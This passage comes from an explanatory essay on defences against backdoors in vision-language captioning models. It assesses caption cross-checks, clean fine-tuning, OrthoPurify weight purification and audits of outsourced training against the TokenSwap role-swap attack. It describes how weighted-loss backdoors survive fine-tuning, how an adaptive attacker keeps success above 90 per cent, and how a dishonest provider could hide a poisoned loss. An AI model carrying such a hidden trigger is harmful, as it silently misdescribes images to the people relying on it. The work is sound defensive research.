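A defender can check a model's captions against a second model from an independent source, and this check doesn't depend on the trigger's form. The defender would show the second model the same picture without the first model's caption, which might influence its answer, ask who is doing what to whom, and compare the answer with the caption. In the closest published evidence, GPT-4o-mini was much better at judging swapped captions when it had a human-written caption for comparison. But the second model's own reading of a picture would be less reliable than a human caption, and nobody has reported how well this check works.

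The main difficulty is that the two models' captions can differ even without a backdoor. One model may write "a man rides a horse" and the other "a horse stands in a field", which differ without reversing any roles. A defender should therefore count only cases where both captions name the same two objects and the same action but reverse the roles. The second model could also make mistakes, especially if it uses a similar image encoder. However, the unpoisoned models in the TokenSwap experiments never swapped roles in the test captions, so role-swapping mistakes may be rare in ordinary photographs.

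A check that runs on every input needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one picture in 10,000 contains a trigger and the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean pictures, the defender gets about 100 false alarms for each triggered picture. False alarms are fairly tolerable with CleanSight because the model still answers, with some image tokens blocked. Sending each flagged caption to a person would be much more expensive, and might only make sense where a reversed role could do serious harm.

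### Cleaning the weights

A customer who receives a fine-tuned version of an open model can check whether the parts that the provider had no reason to change still match the published weights. Any mismatch would be suspicious. This check wouldn't expose TokenSwap, which changes only parts that people normally fine-tune, but the defender would know where to look for a backdoor.

Clean fine-tuning (further training on clean examples) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 39 points for the model trained with the ordinary loss, but by only 20 points for the one trained with the weighted loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra weight makes the backdoor harder to remove. The weighted backdoor was also more persistent when they varied the number of clean examples and the length of fine-tuning. More clean examples helped the defender, but more passes through the same examples did not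 reliably help.

After fine-tuning, the two models were 24 points apart. If each score came from 128 pictures, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap would run from about 12 to 36 points, so the choice of test pictures probably doesn't explain it. But none of the scores with a defence is consistent with a test on 128 pictures, and the paper doesn't give the number of pictures used.

The other defences don't show the same pattern. BYE lowered the ASR by 34 points with the ordinary loss and 33 with the weighted one. Blurring, ZIP and IBD-PSC all lowered it slightly more with the weighted loss. The table therefore supports only the claim that, for one model and one collection of photographs, the weighted backdoor survived clean fine-tuning better than the ordinary one.

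Even there, the weighting may have no effect beyond strengthening the backdoor. Suppose that on a triggered picture, a model trained with the ordinary loss gives the misplaced "cat" a probability of 0.6, a model trained with the weighted loss gives it 0.9, and "dog" is the only alternative. Both models write "cat". If fine-tuning reduces the log-odds of "cat" by 1 in each model, the probabilities fall to 0.36 and 0.77, and only the second model still writes "cat".

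More poisoned examples or longer training with the ordinary loss might give the backdoor the same extra confidence as the weighted loss. To test whether the weighting matters apart from that confidence, researchers would need to start with two equally confident backdoors, one trained with each loss, and fine-tune both several times.

Zhang and colleagues also claim, based on results from an earlier study, that their backdoor resists clean fine-tuning much better than fixed-target backdoors do. Newer experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that fixed-target backdoors, like swaps, can survive it. After they fine-tuned backdoored LLaVA captioning models on 1,000 clean examples for two passes, the fixed phrase still appeared in the captions of 84 to 98 per cent of triggered pictures for five of the six attacks. The two studies trained different parts of LLaVA on different data, so they don't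 show which kind of backdoor is more persistent.

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, removes selected parts of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Let $W_0$ be a matrix of published weights in the adapter and *W* the same matrix in the suspect model. The update is $\Delta W=W-W_0$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into a sum of simple changes:

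$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the corresponding change in its output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that change. OrthoPurify keeps the ten input directions with the largest $\sigma_i$.

To tell which of them are unusual, the defender needs an example of normal fine-tuning. OrthoPurify makes one by training the published weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps. Eight steps are far too few to produce a good model, but the main directions of the update settle within the first few, and further training mostly makes the update larger.

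The method then compares the two sets of directions by their principal angles. An angle near 0° means that both updates share a direction, and one near 90° means that the direction is almost absent from normal fine-tuning. In LLaVA, most angles were below 30°, but for each of the six attacks one exceeded 70°. OrthoPurify removes the directions with an angle above 50°:

$$W_{\text{purified}}=W-\Delta W D D^{\top},$$

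where the columns of *D* are the directions to remove. For an input along one of those directions, the layer goes back to treating it as the published model did. For inputs at right angles to all of them, the layer keeps everything it learned in fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with six attacks and two tasks. The ASR fell to zero in all 24 combinations. Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, although one question-answering score dropped by almost nine points. The result depended on which directions they removed. When they removed the same number chosen at random from the ten, the average ASRs for the six attacks were between 37 and 71 per cent.

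The main tests all used one fixed phrase, "you have been hacked lol", and an extra test chose at random among three fixed targets. The paper cites TokenSwap but doesn't test a swap. This is surprising because Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng, who co-wrote TokenSwap, also worked on both OrthoPurify and CleanSight.

Yang and colleagues argue that OrthoPurify handles several targets because the adapter still has to learn a shortcut that doesn't depend on the picture's content. A swap might rely partly on such a shortcut. If the adapter only signals that the patch is present and the language model makes the swap, removing a few directions could disable the backdoor. But the swap depends on which objects are in the picture and what they are doing, so training may have spread it over directions that ordinary captioning also needs. OrthoPurify would then either miss the backdoor or damage the captions.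 Running it on the existing TokenSwap models would be a simple test.

Customers also can't use OrthoPurify to find out whether a model has a backdoor, because it found directions to remove in clean models too. Removing them slightly raised three of the four clean models' scores but lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. A provider who knows about the defence may also train against it. When Yang and colleagues simulated such an attacker, the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent at the default threshold of 50° whenever the backdoor worked at all. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the rate to zero.

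### Inspecting outsourced training

When another company runs the training, the customer can ask for the code and the data as well as the finished model. The code may contain a loss that gives some tokens extra weight. Researchers use such losses for grammar correction and for reducing false claims about pictures, so finding one isn't proof of an attack, and the customer needs to know which tokens get the extra weight and why.

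One untested check is to run the supplied code on each training example and compare its loss with the ordinary language-modelling loss, calculated separately from the same probabilities. In the earlier invented example of a 12-token caption, the ordinary loss is 1.08 and the ATW loss is 3.58, while on clean examples the two are equal. A difference on only some captions would show the customer which ones are poisoned, whereas a harmless addition to the loss would more often affect every example.

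A dishonest provider could supply code or data that it didn't use. The customer could guard against this by repeating the training and comparing the two models' captions. This is feasible for a small adapter, but it cancels much of the savings from outsourcing. The customer would also have to inspect the data, because a model can learn a swap with the ordinary loss too.
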